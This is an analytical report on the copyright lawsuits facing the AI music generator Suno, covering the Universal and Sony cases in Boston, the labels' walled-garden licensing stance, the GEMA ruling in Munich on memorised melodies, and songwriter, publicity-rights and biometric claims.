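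Stream-ripping could also weaken Suno's fair use defence to the infringement claims, as Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit after judge gives all clear* (2026) suggested. Judges have differed on how to treat the source of training copies. Alsup considered Anthropic's pirated library separately from its training and refused to excuse it as fair use, while Chhabria judged Meta's downloads mainly by their purpose.

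Suno is in a better position than Anthropic in one respect, because it says its audio came from publicly available sources, and the labels themselves put many of their recordings on YouTube. But they uploaded them under terms that prohibit this kind of downloading.

### Standing and the other defences

Suno also argues that the labels have no right to bring the circumvention claim. Article III of the US Constitution requires a plaintiff to have a real injury to sue in federal court, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act limits these claims to a "person injured" by the violation. Suno says that at least one label fails the constitutional test and that none meets the statutory one.

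Suno did not explain why in its answer, but the obvious argument is that the cipher belongs to YouTube, which has not joined the lawsuit. The labels say that circumvention injured them by letting Suno copy their recordings on a huge scale. That injury is fairly direct if Suno took the recordings from YouTube, but harder to prove if the copying turns out to be fair use. These two defences do not affect the infringement claims.

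Under the doctrine of copyright misuse, a court can refuse to enforce a copyright while its owner is using it to break competition law or extend a monopoly unlawfully. Suno accuses the labels of "anticompetitive activities that extend an unlawful monopoly" over music. If Suno proved this, the labels might be unable to enforce the copyrights concerned until the misuse stopped.

Suno makes the accusation "on information and belief" and does not identify any specific agreement or act. It has used the same wording since August 2024, according to Music Business Worldwide. Three competitors suing together over similar infringements is not enough by itself to support the accusation, because companies have a right to take their complaints to court. Warner's decision to license Suno also makes it harder to argue that the majors jointly refused to deal with the company. Suno would need evidence from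 discovery, such as messages in which the labels coordinated their licensing terms.

Some of Suno's 13 defences look weaker still. It says that any copying was de minimis, or too small to matter, which is hard to reconcile with taking whole recordings. It also says it may have had an express or implied licence, without identifying one. Defendants often list every defence they might later need, so Suno may never argue these in court.

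### What retiring the old models changes

Suno stopped offering its earlier models in September 2026, but this does not undo any copying it did to train them. The labels had already argued in their amended complaint that Suno infringed "the moment it copied" their recordings, and that later changes to its service would not alter this. If training was not fair use, Suno would owe damages for the older models even if it never used them again.

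The withdrawal matters more to the labels' request for an injunction, a court order to stop the infringement. When v5.5 was Suno's main model, an injunction could have shut down most of the service. An injunction against v5.5 would now have little effect on subscribers, who use v6. The labels would need to win their claim about v6 to threaten the service again, so the second lawsuit is more important than the number of recordings suggests.

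Suno also no longer earns money directly from new songs made with the old models. If the labels claimed Suno's profits instead of statutory damages, their case could be simpler for income earned before 9 September 2026 than for income from v6.

Suno can't simply delete the copied recordings in its old training files, because both sides need them as evidence. If the labels win, they could ask the court to order Suno to destroy the files after the case.

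### The schedule

Saylor changed the timetable for the first case on 30 October 2026.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 20 November 2026 | Both sides finish gathering facts on the circumvention claim |
| 28 January 2027 | First reports from expert witnesses |
| 22 June 2027 | Dispositive motions |

Dispositive motions ask a judge to decide all or part of a case without a trial. Both sides are likely to ask Saylor for summary judgment on fair use, which he can grant if there is no genuine dispute about the important facts. The expert reports will matter most for market dilution, because the labels need an expert to estimate their lost income from figures on uploads and plays.

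The deadline for these motions has moved twice, from 8 January 2027, set in a March 2026 order, to 9 April and now to 22 June. Saylor had refused the extra recordings partly to avoid delay, but the circumvention claim he allowed on the same day has led to a separate round of fact-finding.

After June, the two sides will need time to answer each other's motions, and Saylor will probably hold a hearing. If he rejects the fair use defence, a jury may have to decide damages, and the losing side can appeal. The new timetable is the latest reported order in either case, so Suno's request to pause the second lawsuit appears undecided.

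## Why Universal and Sony have not licensed Suno

Universal and Sony both license music to AI companies, so they do not oppose all AI music. Universal's main public objection to Suno is that users can download generated songs and release them elsewhere. Sony's reasons are less clear, because it is also suing Udio, a song generator that no longer allows downloads.

### Universal's deal with Udio

Universal settled with Udio on 29 October 2025, four weeks before Warner settled with Suno. The settlement included an undisclosed amount of compensation. Universal also licensed its recordings and compositions for a new subscription service, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music settles Udio lawsuit, strikes deal for licensed AI music platform* (2025). In their joint announcement, Universal Music Group (2025) and Udio said the service would launch in 2026 and use models trained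 on authorised and licensed music.

The new service is meant for fans who want to change songs they already know. In *A New Era of Music*, Udio's chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, said fans would be able to hear a favourite song in another genre, combine two artists, or make new music in an artist's voice and style. Artists will set the permissions, so a singer could allow covers in other genres but not imitations of her voice.

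Artists have to agree before their recordings appear on Udio, according to *AI Music With Major-Label Support*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. They get one payment for letting Udio train on their music and another when subscribers use that music to make something.

Subscribers can share their creations with each other but cannot take them anywhere else, an arrangement the music industry calls a walled garden. Udio applied the rule to its existing generator on the day of the announcement, months before it had a new service to offer. Sanchez told users that he hated removing downloads. He gave every subscriber 1,000 credits that never expire, and another 1,200 to those on the Standard and Pro plans.

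Extra credits were little use to someone who had planned to release an album made with Udio. Users complained, and Udio reopened downloads of existing songs for 48 hours. In July 2026 it added digital rights management, which encrypts a stream so that only approved players can decode it (Advanced Television, *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform*, 2026). This makes copying harder, but users can still record the sound from a speaker with a microphone.

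ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026) described the new service as still in development on 10 September 2026. Axios reported that Robert Kyncl's staff note that week also listed Udio among the Warner partners that had yet to launch remix services. The response of Universal's biggest stars is also uncertain. No big-name artist had publicly joined the new licensed services by 6 October, according to Stenlund's *Skivbranschen tvingas närma sig AI-musik* (2026), an article for the Swedish business site Realtid.

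### Where a generated song may go

A paid Suno subscriber can use one of their monthly downloads to release a song made with v6 on Spotify, where it competes with Universal's artists for plays. Udio users can play their songs only to other Udio users.

| Service | Licensed by | May a generated song leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Suno v6 | Warner, BMG, Believe | Yes, within the download caps |
| Udio | Universal, Warner and others | No |
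| Spotify's planned remix tool | Universal, Merlin and others | No |
| ElevenLabs' planned remix service | Universal | Not announced |

Warner accepted both approaches within a week, agreeing to a closed platform at Udio and downloads at Suno. Universal has so far announced no deal that lets songs leave the platform. On its half-year earnings call, Universal Music Group (2026) described the Spotify tool as working inside a "self-contained environment".

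Universal Music Group (2026) announced its ElevenLabs deal on 10 September, the week v6 came out. Fans will be able to make remixes and mashups of songs by participating artists, but the companies did not say whether fans could download the results. ElevenLabs will keep the service separate from ElevenMusic, its existing generator of original songs. Universal is therefore willing to work with a company that also runs a general song generator. A similar arrangement, with Universal's music confined to a closed product, might suit Suno's planned fan remixes, but neither Suno nor Universal has publicly proposed one.

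### Universal's case for a closed platform

Michael Nash, Universal's chief digital officer, explained the policy on a Billboard podcast in January 2026. He said fans should be able to interact deeply with artists' music, but not take the results off the platform and post them on Spotify, Amazon or Apple. Otherwise, he said, the service would be using artists' music and reputation to "compete with the artist on other platforms". Asked why Universal had no deal with Suno, he said he had to be careful because of the lawsuit but indicated that the walled garden was a key difference, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal and Suno are in a PR battle over ‘walled gardens’* (2026).

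Nash's argument is strongest for remixes. If a fan puts new drums under a Universal singer's vocal and uploads the result to Spotify, people who search for the singer may play the remix instead of the original. The argument is weaker for an ordinary v6 song made from a text prompt, which uses nobody's name or voice and competes with the singer much as any other new song does.

Universal is worried about the number of those songs. In his annual memo to staff, its chief executive, Lucian Grainge, warned against business models that "promote the exponential growth of AI slop on streaming platforms". He told investors that Universal's agreements with Spotify, YouTube, Amazon and Deezer already include protection against the dilution of royalties. But a streaming service has to recognise an AI song before it can withhold royalties from it. A closed platform doesn't require this detection because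 its songs never reach the streaming services.

The financial harm so far appears small. Universal has told investors that AI isn't hurting its revenue, according to Wieduwilt, who writes about AI music. A lobbyist quoted in the same article took this as proof that dilution has no basis in fact. That goes too far, since Universal can reasonably try to prevent a loss it expects.

A closed platform also can't stop people from listening to generated songs instead of Universal's. CC Gong of Menlo Ventures, one of Suno's investors, wrote in early 2026 that she had moved most of her listening to Suno because she was tired of Spotify's recommendations. She later deleted the post, Complete Music Update (2026) reported. If she had moved to Udio's new service instead, Spotify would still have lost her listening time, but Universal would have been paid for some of her use of it.

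Keeping remixes within one service may also be commercially attractive. Complete Music Update noted that American households spend an average of 14 dollars a month on recorded music and 69 dollars on video, partly because each video service has programmes the others lack. Fans who build a library of remixes that they can't move to another service might likewise pay for several music services. This is the publication's inference, and Universal has not given it as a reason.

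### The case for allowing downloads

Suno's Paul Sinclair argued against the walled-garden policy in February 2026. He said that if the industry had locked music into closed systems over the past 25 years, it would not have streaming, or billions of people legally using music in their own videos. Streaming is a poor example, because Spotify doesn't let subscribers take its songs away as ordinary files either. User-made videos support his argument better, because a song in a home video can spread across several sites and earn money for its owner on each.

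Suno also has a business reason to keep offering downloads, which it sells as part of its paid plans. Songwriters who use Suno to make demos would get little from a service that did not let them download the demos.

Kyncl defends Warner's deal with Suno mostly by predicting what users would do if labels shut Suno down. Users "don't really care about the lawsuits", he told Semafor's Mixed Signals podcast on 14 August. He expects them to move to another service, perhaps an unlicensed open-source model "in a place that we can't touch". He would rather get a popular service to accept licences, as he says he did at YouTube, where he worked from 2010 to 2022, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Robert Kyncl justifies Suno deal* (2026).

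Some evidence supports this prediction. *On… Suno, Songkick, and a Reddit Revolt* (Ingham, 2025) reports that Suno users on Reddit called for a Chinese copy of the service after the Warner deal. However, such posts show only what some users wanted, and many who threaten to leave Suno stay. An open model would also have to sound good enough to replace v6.

Kyncl shares some of Universal's concern. He told Semafor that the greater risk was a mass of average music for passive listening, which would take money from the pool that pays artists. He wants to deal with AI songs when they reach a streaming service. Warner has signed more agreements that require services to identify fully AI-generated tracks and exclude them from the shared royalties, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music expects AI music deals to boost subscription streaming revenue* (2026). Kyncl put such tracks at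 1 to 3 per cent of listening on Deezer, more than Denis Ladegaillerie's estimate for all streams but far below their share of uploads.

If these exclusions work, people could listen to v6 songs on Spotify without those songs taking a share of Warner's royalties. Complete Music Update noted that independent musicians may not have the bargaining power to get the same protection. The exclusions might also miss songs that a person has partly rewritten or sung over.

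Warner has a further reason to want Suno to grow. Kyncl said in March that all of Warner's AI deals pay a variable amount instead of a flat fee, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Robert Kyncl talks Suno, AI, the value of music and more*. Music Business Worldwide also heard that Warner had received shares in Suno, which the companies have not confirmed. But Suno may not keep growing. Complete Music Update reported that, according to Suno's pitch to investors, only 25 per cent of subscribers remained after 30 days.

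### Sony's position

Sony has talked more about permission than Universal has, and less about downloads. In May 2024 its music chief, Rob Stringer, said that the company would follow its artists' wishes on AI but that unlicensed use of music was unacceptable, according to Complete Music Update's *AI is a “generational inflection point” for the music business* (2024). That month Sony also wrote to 700 AI developers and streaming services to forbid training on its recordings and compositions. Music Business Worldwide reported that Sony remained open to negotiating licences.

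Sony has since granted at least one such licence, joining Universal and Warner in November 2025 in licensing music to the start-up Klay, according to North State Journal's *Sony, Warner, Universal sign AI music licensing deals with startup Klay* (2025). Klay was building its model only on licensed recordings, whereas Suno and Udio had trained theirs before seeking licences.

Sony is the only major label that has not settled with Udio. In April 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein in New York let Sony pursue a claim that Udio had illegally ripped streams from YouTube, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator’s Dismissal Bid* (2026). A month later, Sony asked to add 30,442 recordings to the case. The court refused on 29 June but said Sony could seek damages for the recordings elsewhere.

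Sony and nine affiliated labels therefore filed a second lawsuit against Udio on 20 July over 30,117 recordings. They include songs by Beyoncé, Bob Dylan and Michael Jackson, according to Engadget's *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio*. At the maximum of 150,000 dollars per recording, damages would be 4.5 billion dollars, although an award of that size is as unlikely as it is against Suno. Sony says the list is only a small part of what Udio copied, and that its experts matched hundreds of thousands of Sony recordings to Udio's training data. Universal and Sony did the same against Suno two months later.

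By July, Udio had licences from Universal, Warner, the independent labels' agency Merlin, the publisher Kobalt, Believe and the National Music Publishers' Association. Sony argues in its complaint against Udio that this "belated embrace of licensing" only underscores that the earlier copying was unlawful, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sues Udio again* (2026).

Udio's ban on downloads has not been enough for Sony, so a similar ban by Suno might not be enough either. Sony may want more money for past copying, stricter terms for the future, or a court ruling. It has not publicly said what Udio or Suno would have to offer.

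### The stalled talks

News Quantified quoted Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, as saying that working with the music industry is "the only way that this works". On 7 April 2026, the Financial Times reported that Suno and Universal had made little substantive progress in recent months and that Suno had not been able to reach a deal with Sony, the other remaining major. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno’s licensing talks with major labels in limbo with ‘no path forward’* (2026) quoted an unnamed person involved as saying, "There is no path forward with the current proposal."

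The newspaper's sources said the music companies rejected Suno's model for distributing songs. Bandwagon, summarising the report, said Universal and Suno disagreed over whether songs should stay inside Suno's app. Suno said it wanted to work with the industry to find new income for artists.

The download caps, v6 and the licences from BMG and Believe did not lead to a settlement with Universal and Sony. The two companies sued again on 18 September, just over a week after v6 came out, and Suno has asked the court to pause that case. Neither side has publicly announced new talks.

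### Money, market share and the courts

Nash's comments and the Financial Times report are good evidence that downloads are a large part of Universal's dispute with Suno. Other explanations could also be true, but the evidence for them is weaker.

Price is the best supported of these explanations. AI Law Wiki's *News UMG Sony Suno Settlement Impasse April 2026* (2026), citing Digital Music News, says the talks stalled over fees and equity. This account is secondhand, but it doesn't contradict the Financial Times report, because a label might accept downloads for a high enough fee.

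Ingham raised the same possibility in December 2025, using Suno's investor pitch. Suno planned to spend 15 per cent of a 250-million-dollar funding round on data and 5 per cent on partnerships, or 50 million dollars in total. He doubted that this would pay for settlements with all three majors. At the rate Anthropic paid authors, the recordings in Universal and Sony's two lawsuits alone would cost about 182 million dollars. But the pitch is weak evidence of what Suno can afford now, because its spending percentages added up to 110 and Suno raised over 400 million dollars more in June.

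Market share may help explain why Universal has not licensed Suno, though this is an inference. Universal says its artists have held almost 14 of the top 20 places on the industry's annual list of bestsellers, on average, over the past decade, so it has a lot to lose if AI songs dilute streaming royalties. If songs exported from Suno cost rights holders 100 million dollars a year, a company with 30 per cent of royalties would lose 30 million and one with 15 per cent would lose 15 million. If Suno offered each of them 20 million, the payment would cover only the smaller company's loss.

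Universal could demand a larger payment to match its larger catalogue, though, and it would suffer the dilution whether or not it signed. Refusing makes financial sense only if it could pressure Suno into paying more or keeping songs on its platform, or if signing would weaken Universal's position with other services. Spotify, for example, might ask why its remixes had to stay on its platform when Suno's songs did not.

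The idea that the labels are waiting for a fair use ruling is also an inference, and it fits Sony better than Universal. Universal settled with Udio without waiting for a ruling and was still negotiating with Suno in the spring. Sony is suing both companies and could benefit from a precedent against either. In a hypothetical case where a label could get $100 million now, or wait and get $300 million after a win and nothing after a loss, waiting would bring in more on average if its chance of winning were above one in three, ignoring delay and legal costs.

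Even if the court in Boston ruled that training is fair use, Suno would still need permission from Universal and Sony to offer fans remixes of their recordings. This makes waiting less risky for the two labels, and it would give Suno a reason to negotiate even after a complete victory.

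## Claims by songwriters, publishers and performers

Suno would still face lawsuits over rights that record labels don't control, even if Universal and Sony licensed all their recordings to it. The German band Alphaville released "Forever Young" on a Warner label in 1984, so Warner can presumably license that recording to Suno. The composition has a separate copyright, which belongs to its three writers. Two of them backed a lawsuit in Munich that Suno lost on 31 July 2026.

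GEMA, the German collecting society for composers, lyricists and music publishers, brought the case over the music of six songs. It made no claim over the lyrics or any recording, so permission from record labels would not have been a defence.

### How GEMA got Suno to reproduce the songs

GEMA sued Suno on 21 January 2025. Suno had not responded to repeated requests to take a licence, according to GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*. GEMA's staff and lawyers tested versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's model by entering each song's original lyrics, its title and a short description of its style, with no instructions about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. The table is based on the full judgment, LG München I (2026).

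| Song | Style entered | Identical prompts | What the judges found in the generated song |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | Schlager (sentimental German pop) | 176 | Same key and tempo, nearly identical chorus melody |
| "Big in Japan" | 80s, synth pop, male voices | 124 | A match for every note of the verse melody |
| "Daddy Cool" | 70s, disco, electronic, soul, funk | 14 | Same question-and-answer phrasing, simpler bass riff |
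| "Forever Young" | 80s, synth pop, male voices | 12 | Nearly identical verse melody over a doubled beat |
| "Rasputin" | Disco, late 70s | 8 | Same rhythm, with a chorus like a lower harmony part |
| "Mambo No. 5" (chorus only) | Latino pop | 4 | Same repeated melody, with some notes slightly flat |

GEMA's 338 prompts produced 676 songs, two per prompt. For each original, GEMA gave the court only the song that it thought showed the copying most clearly, though it said others infringed too. The tests show that Suno's models could reproduce the originals, but not how often they did.

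Identical prompts gave different results because Suno's software makes some choices at random, so one attempt may follow the original tune while another departs from it. According to the judgment, the system combined an autoregressive model with a diffusion model.

Suno argued that GEMA had provoked the similarities, because the full lyrics of a song dictate its syllables, stresses and rhythm. The judges accepted that words influence where the stresses fall, but said the same words can be sung to completely different notes. That answer is convincing for "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young", where the pitches match closely. It is weaker for "Rasputin", where the lyrics could partly explain the identical rhythm, the chorus only partly follows the original notes, and the original verse already echoes a folk song. The judges relied on the way "Rasputin" combines that verse with a contrasting chorus,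 a combination they could still recognise in Suno's version.

GEMA called the generated songs indistinguishable from the originals, but the court described several of them as simplified versions. The court only had to decide whether an average listener would recognise the creative parts of the original. The judges counted themselves as average listeners, played all the tracks in court and refused Suno's request for an independent expert.

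### Does the model contain the songs?

The court held that Suno had infringed the composers' rights by copying the songs for training in the United States, by storing them in a model on German servers, and by offering and reproducing them through its generator.

The finding on storage is the most disputed. Under German law, a copy is any physical form from which people can perceive a work, with a device if necessary. An MP3 file counts, although it discards much of the original sound. The judges applied the same reasoning to Suno's parameters and concluded that the model contains a copy of "Forever Young" if a simple prompt makes it produce a recognisable version, even though it holds no audio file.

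Suno replied that its model's parameters could not hold even 1 per cent of the training data. A model that stored 0.1 per cent of 10 million recordings would still contain 10,000 songs. The court considered Suno's argument irrelevant because GEMA only had to show that the model had stored six songs.

Suno also relied on an EU ruling that copyright cannot protect the taste of a cheese spread, because nobody can identify a taste precisely enough. Suno argued that the parameters did not contain the songs in a precisely identifiable form either. The judges answered that the ruling was about what counts as a work, and that music clearly does.

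Suno's better argument is that being likely to produce a tune is different from storing a copy of it. The High Court in London ruled in November 2025 that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because the model did not store the images used to train it. The Munich judges had evidence of close reproduction and said Suno had offered no plausible alternative explanation for the similarities. Suno did not dispute that the six songs were in its training data.

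A higher court may soon review this reasoning. The Munich court had already ruled against OpenAI in November 2025 over song lyrics stored in its models, and OpenAI's appeal is pending, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026).

### Text and data mining

EU law lets developers copy works they can lawfully access so that software can look for patterns in them, unless the owners have reserved their rights. The Munich court said this exception covers copies made to prepare training data, but not copies that remain in the finished model. It added that the exception does not allow developers to train a model on copyrighted music if they cannot prevent the model from memorising songs.

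The exception also did not apply because Suno had bypassed YouTube's rolling cipher, which made its access to the files unlawful. Suno could solve that problem for v6 by using recordings supplied by Warner, but this would not help if v6 memorised a melody from them. The court also rejected Suno's argument that publishing a summary of its training data under the EU's AI Act would be enough to comply with copyright law.

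The judges held Suno, not the user, responsible for the generated songs because Suno chose the training data and simple prompts leave the musical content to the model. SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026) explains that GEMA lost one claim, over the right to make a work available to the public. That right applies when people can get a work whenever they choose, and someone who may need 176 attempts cannot do that. GEMA won on a broader right of public communication.

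### A German ruling on American fair use

German law allows a collecting society to bring all its claims against one infringer in a single court. The Munich court therefore also judged Suno's training in the United States, and it applied US law to that part of the case. According to SKW Schwarz, a German law firm, the court found that all four fair use factors weighed against Suno.

The Munich judges relied on songs that closely resembled the originals, so their ruling conflicts less than it seems to with the US rulings for Anthropic and Meta. They noted that the judge in the Anthropic case had said he would have decided differently if Claude's output had infringed. In Boston, Universal and Sony have not alleged that Suno's songs copy their recordings, so much of the Munich reasoning would not help them. It also does not bind Judge Saylor. On the rolling cipher, the Munich judges found that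 Suno had broken the US law on circumvention and counted this as bad faith, while Saylor has left open whether Suno broke that law.

The Munich court acknowledged that a country can enforce its judgments abroad only with the other country's consent. GEMA would therefore need a US court's help to enforce the training ban in the United States, although it could pursue fines against any assets Suno has in Germany.

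### The orders and v6

The court banned Suno from using the six works in training, its models, its service or generated songs without GEMA's consent. Each breach can cost Suno up to 250,000 euros. Suno must also tell GEMA how much it used four of the songs and what it earned from them, and pay damages for those four. The amount of damages has not been set, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno loses copyright infringement lawsuit brought by GEMA in Germany*. Once the judgment is final, GEMA may publish the ruling in the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* at Suno's expense.

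The ban covers the two Alphaville songs, "Forever Young" and "Big in Japan", but the orders on revenue and damages do not, presumably because the songs' third co-writer had not signed GEMA's agreement for the case. In Germany, any co-writer can go to court to stop an infringement, but the writers have to license their song jointly. If two of the three writers gave Suno permission, the third could still block the use.

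The judgment is not final. Suno said it disagreed and was considering an appeal, according to Chorally's *German Suno ruling puts AI music licensing under the spotlight*, but it is unclear whether the company has filed one. GEMA can enforce the orders in the meantime if it provides security of 150,000 euros for each of the four parts of the ban.

The court made no finding about v6, which came out almost six weeks later. It based the ban's wording on what had happened with versions 3.5 and 4, but said Suno could be expected to work out whether the ban covered similar conduct. If v6 produced a recognisable "Forever Young", GEMA could argue that Suno had breached the existing ban. Training v6 on Warner's recording of the song without GEMA's consent would probably also breach the ban, even if Warner had supplied the file.

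Retiring the old models does not lift the ban. German courts presume that an infringer may infringe again until it formally promises to pay a penalty if it does, and Suno had made no such promise. In April 2026, Suno told the court that it no longer kept any model parameters on German servers, but the judges disregarded this because it came too late. If v6's parameters are also kept off German servers, the finding about storage in Germany may not apply to it, but the ban on recognisable songs still would.

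GEMA would also find it harder to repeat its test on v6, since Suno says it now blocks users from entering protected lyrics. GEMA argues that such filters only stop the model from producing a song and don't remove a melody already stored in it.

Complete Music Update's *Songwriter AI victory in Europe as GEMA beats Suno in copyright lawsuit* concluded that, in practice, Suno must stop using GEMA's entire repertoire or get a licence. GEMA sued over only six songs to keep the evidence manageable. The ban legally covers only those six, but GEMA could use the same arguments in a case about other songs.

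Suno's licence from BMG solves only part of this problem, because it covers only the compositions that BMG controls. Songwriters in the Munich case had signed agreements giving GEMA the exclusive right to license their music for AI training and output. If any of BMG's German songwriters have signed similar agreements, BMG may be unable to license those uses of their songs. Suno can most easily get the missing rights through a licence from GEMA, which the judges mentioned as a way to avoid the ban.

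### Koda, SOCAN and Round Hill

Three other organisations have sued Suno on behalf of songwriters or publishers. No ruling on Suno's liability is known in any of these cases.

The Danish collecting society Koda sued Suno in November 2025. The GEMA judgment isn't binding in Denmark, but it may influence the Danish court because the Munich court applied EU copyright directives that Denmark must also follow. A licence for recordings would not affect Koda's claim, and a publisher's licence would address it only for rights that the publisher could grant without Koda.

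The Canadian collecting society SOCAN sued Suno on 2 September 2026, a week before Suno released v6. Canada's counterpart to fair use, "fair dealing", covers only listed purposes, including research, education and parody. Suno could argue that training is research, a term Canada's Supreme Court has interpreted broadly enough to include commercial work. It would still have to show that copying so much music was fair. As in Denmark, permission from record labels would not give Suno the songwriters' rights.

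On 17 August 2026, the music publisher Round Hill sued Suno and Bright Data, which sells web-scraping services. Round Hill says damages could approach or exceed $1 billion. Even at the US maximum for wilful infringement, it would need to win on about 6,700 compositions to reach that figure, so the estimate is best read as an upper limit.

Licensed training data could help Suno defend against future claims by Round Hill, but only if the licences cover Round Hill's compositions. The licences would not settle claims over Suno's earlier models or affect Bright Data's liability, which would depend on Bright Data's own part in any copying.

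### Independent musicians

The country singer Tony Justice and other independent musicians are suing Suno, alleging that it downloaded their songs from YouTube, trained on them and generated music that is the same or substantially similar, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno* (2026). The allegation about generated music goes further than Universal and Sony's case. In August, Saylor allowed the musicians' circumvention claim to continue.

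Independent musicians often own both their recordings and their compositions, so a deal with a major label covers neither. Leaving these musicians' songs out of v6 would address their complaint about new training but not about the old models. Suno could also license their music with their consent, either directly or through a distributor such as Believe.

### Names and voices

The singer-songwriter Jason Isbell filed a proposed class action against Suno in Boston on 31 August 2026 with David Lowery of the bands Cracker and Camper Van Beethoven, the blues musician Guy Forsyth and the saxophonist Eduardo Calle, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action*. The lawsuit contains no copyright claim. A judge must approve the class before the four can represent other musicians.

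The plaintiffs accuse Suno of violating their publicity rights by using their identities commercially without consent. According to FindLaw, they say that when a user enters a musician's name, Suno generates songs, descriptions and images that evoke that musician. They also claim that Suno built its model to "index musicians by name", Complete Music Update reported in *Latest Suno lawsuit accuses AI company of violating the publicity rights* (2026).

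Suno says the claim has no merit. It has also said it keeps artists' names out of its training descriptions and replaces them in prompts. *Jason Isbell Sues Suno Alleging AI System Is Using Musicians' Identities* (Bland, 2026) reports that the musicians accuse Suno of misleading people about what it prohibits.

If Suno's account is accurate, it weakens the claim that the model itself connects names with sounds. But the musicians could argue that the system that replaces names with descriptions does much the same thing. To turn "Jason Isbell" into a description of his music, Suno's software has to detect his name and link it to how he sounds. Suno could reply that the description covers only a general style, which anyone may imitate.

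US courts have previously treated a singer's voice as separate from the rights in a song. In 1988, a federal appeals court in California allowed Bette Midler to sue over a Ford advertisement in which another singer imitated her. The advertising agency had a licence for the song, but that did not give it the right to imitate Midler's voice. Her case was stronger than Isbell's in one respect, because the agency had deliberately hired someone to sound like her, whereas Suno's users choose which musician to ask for.

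Licensing the recordings would do little to resolve Isbell's claim, because a label can own a recording without having the right to license the singer's name to Suno. Consent from the musicians would resolve it. Suno plans to ask for consent in its future artist products, but the consent of artists who join would not bind those who refuse.

Musicians in Illinois allege in proposed class actions that Suno, Udio's parent company and Google violated the state's biometric privacy law by collecting their voiceprints, according to ABA Journal's *Musicians in this state are suing AI companies under biometric privacy law*. A voiceprint is a set of measurements that can identify a person by their voice. The law generally requires a company to inform people and get their written consent before collecting one.

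Suno may argue that training a music model does not collect voiceprints, because the model learns how singing sounds without measuring voices to identify anyone. If the court disagrees, a label's licence would help Suno only if the singer had also given the consent the law requires. Warner may have such consent from some of its singers, but a contract that only gives it ownership of their recordings would probably not be enough.
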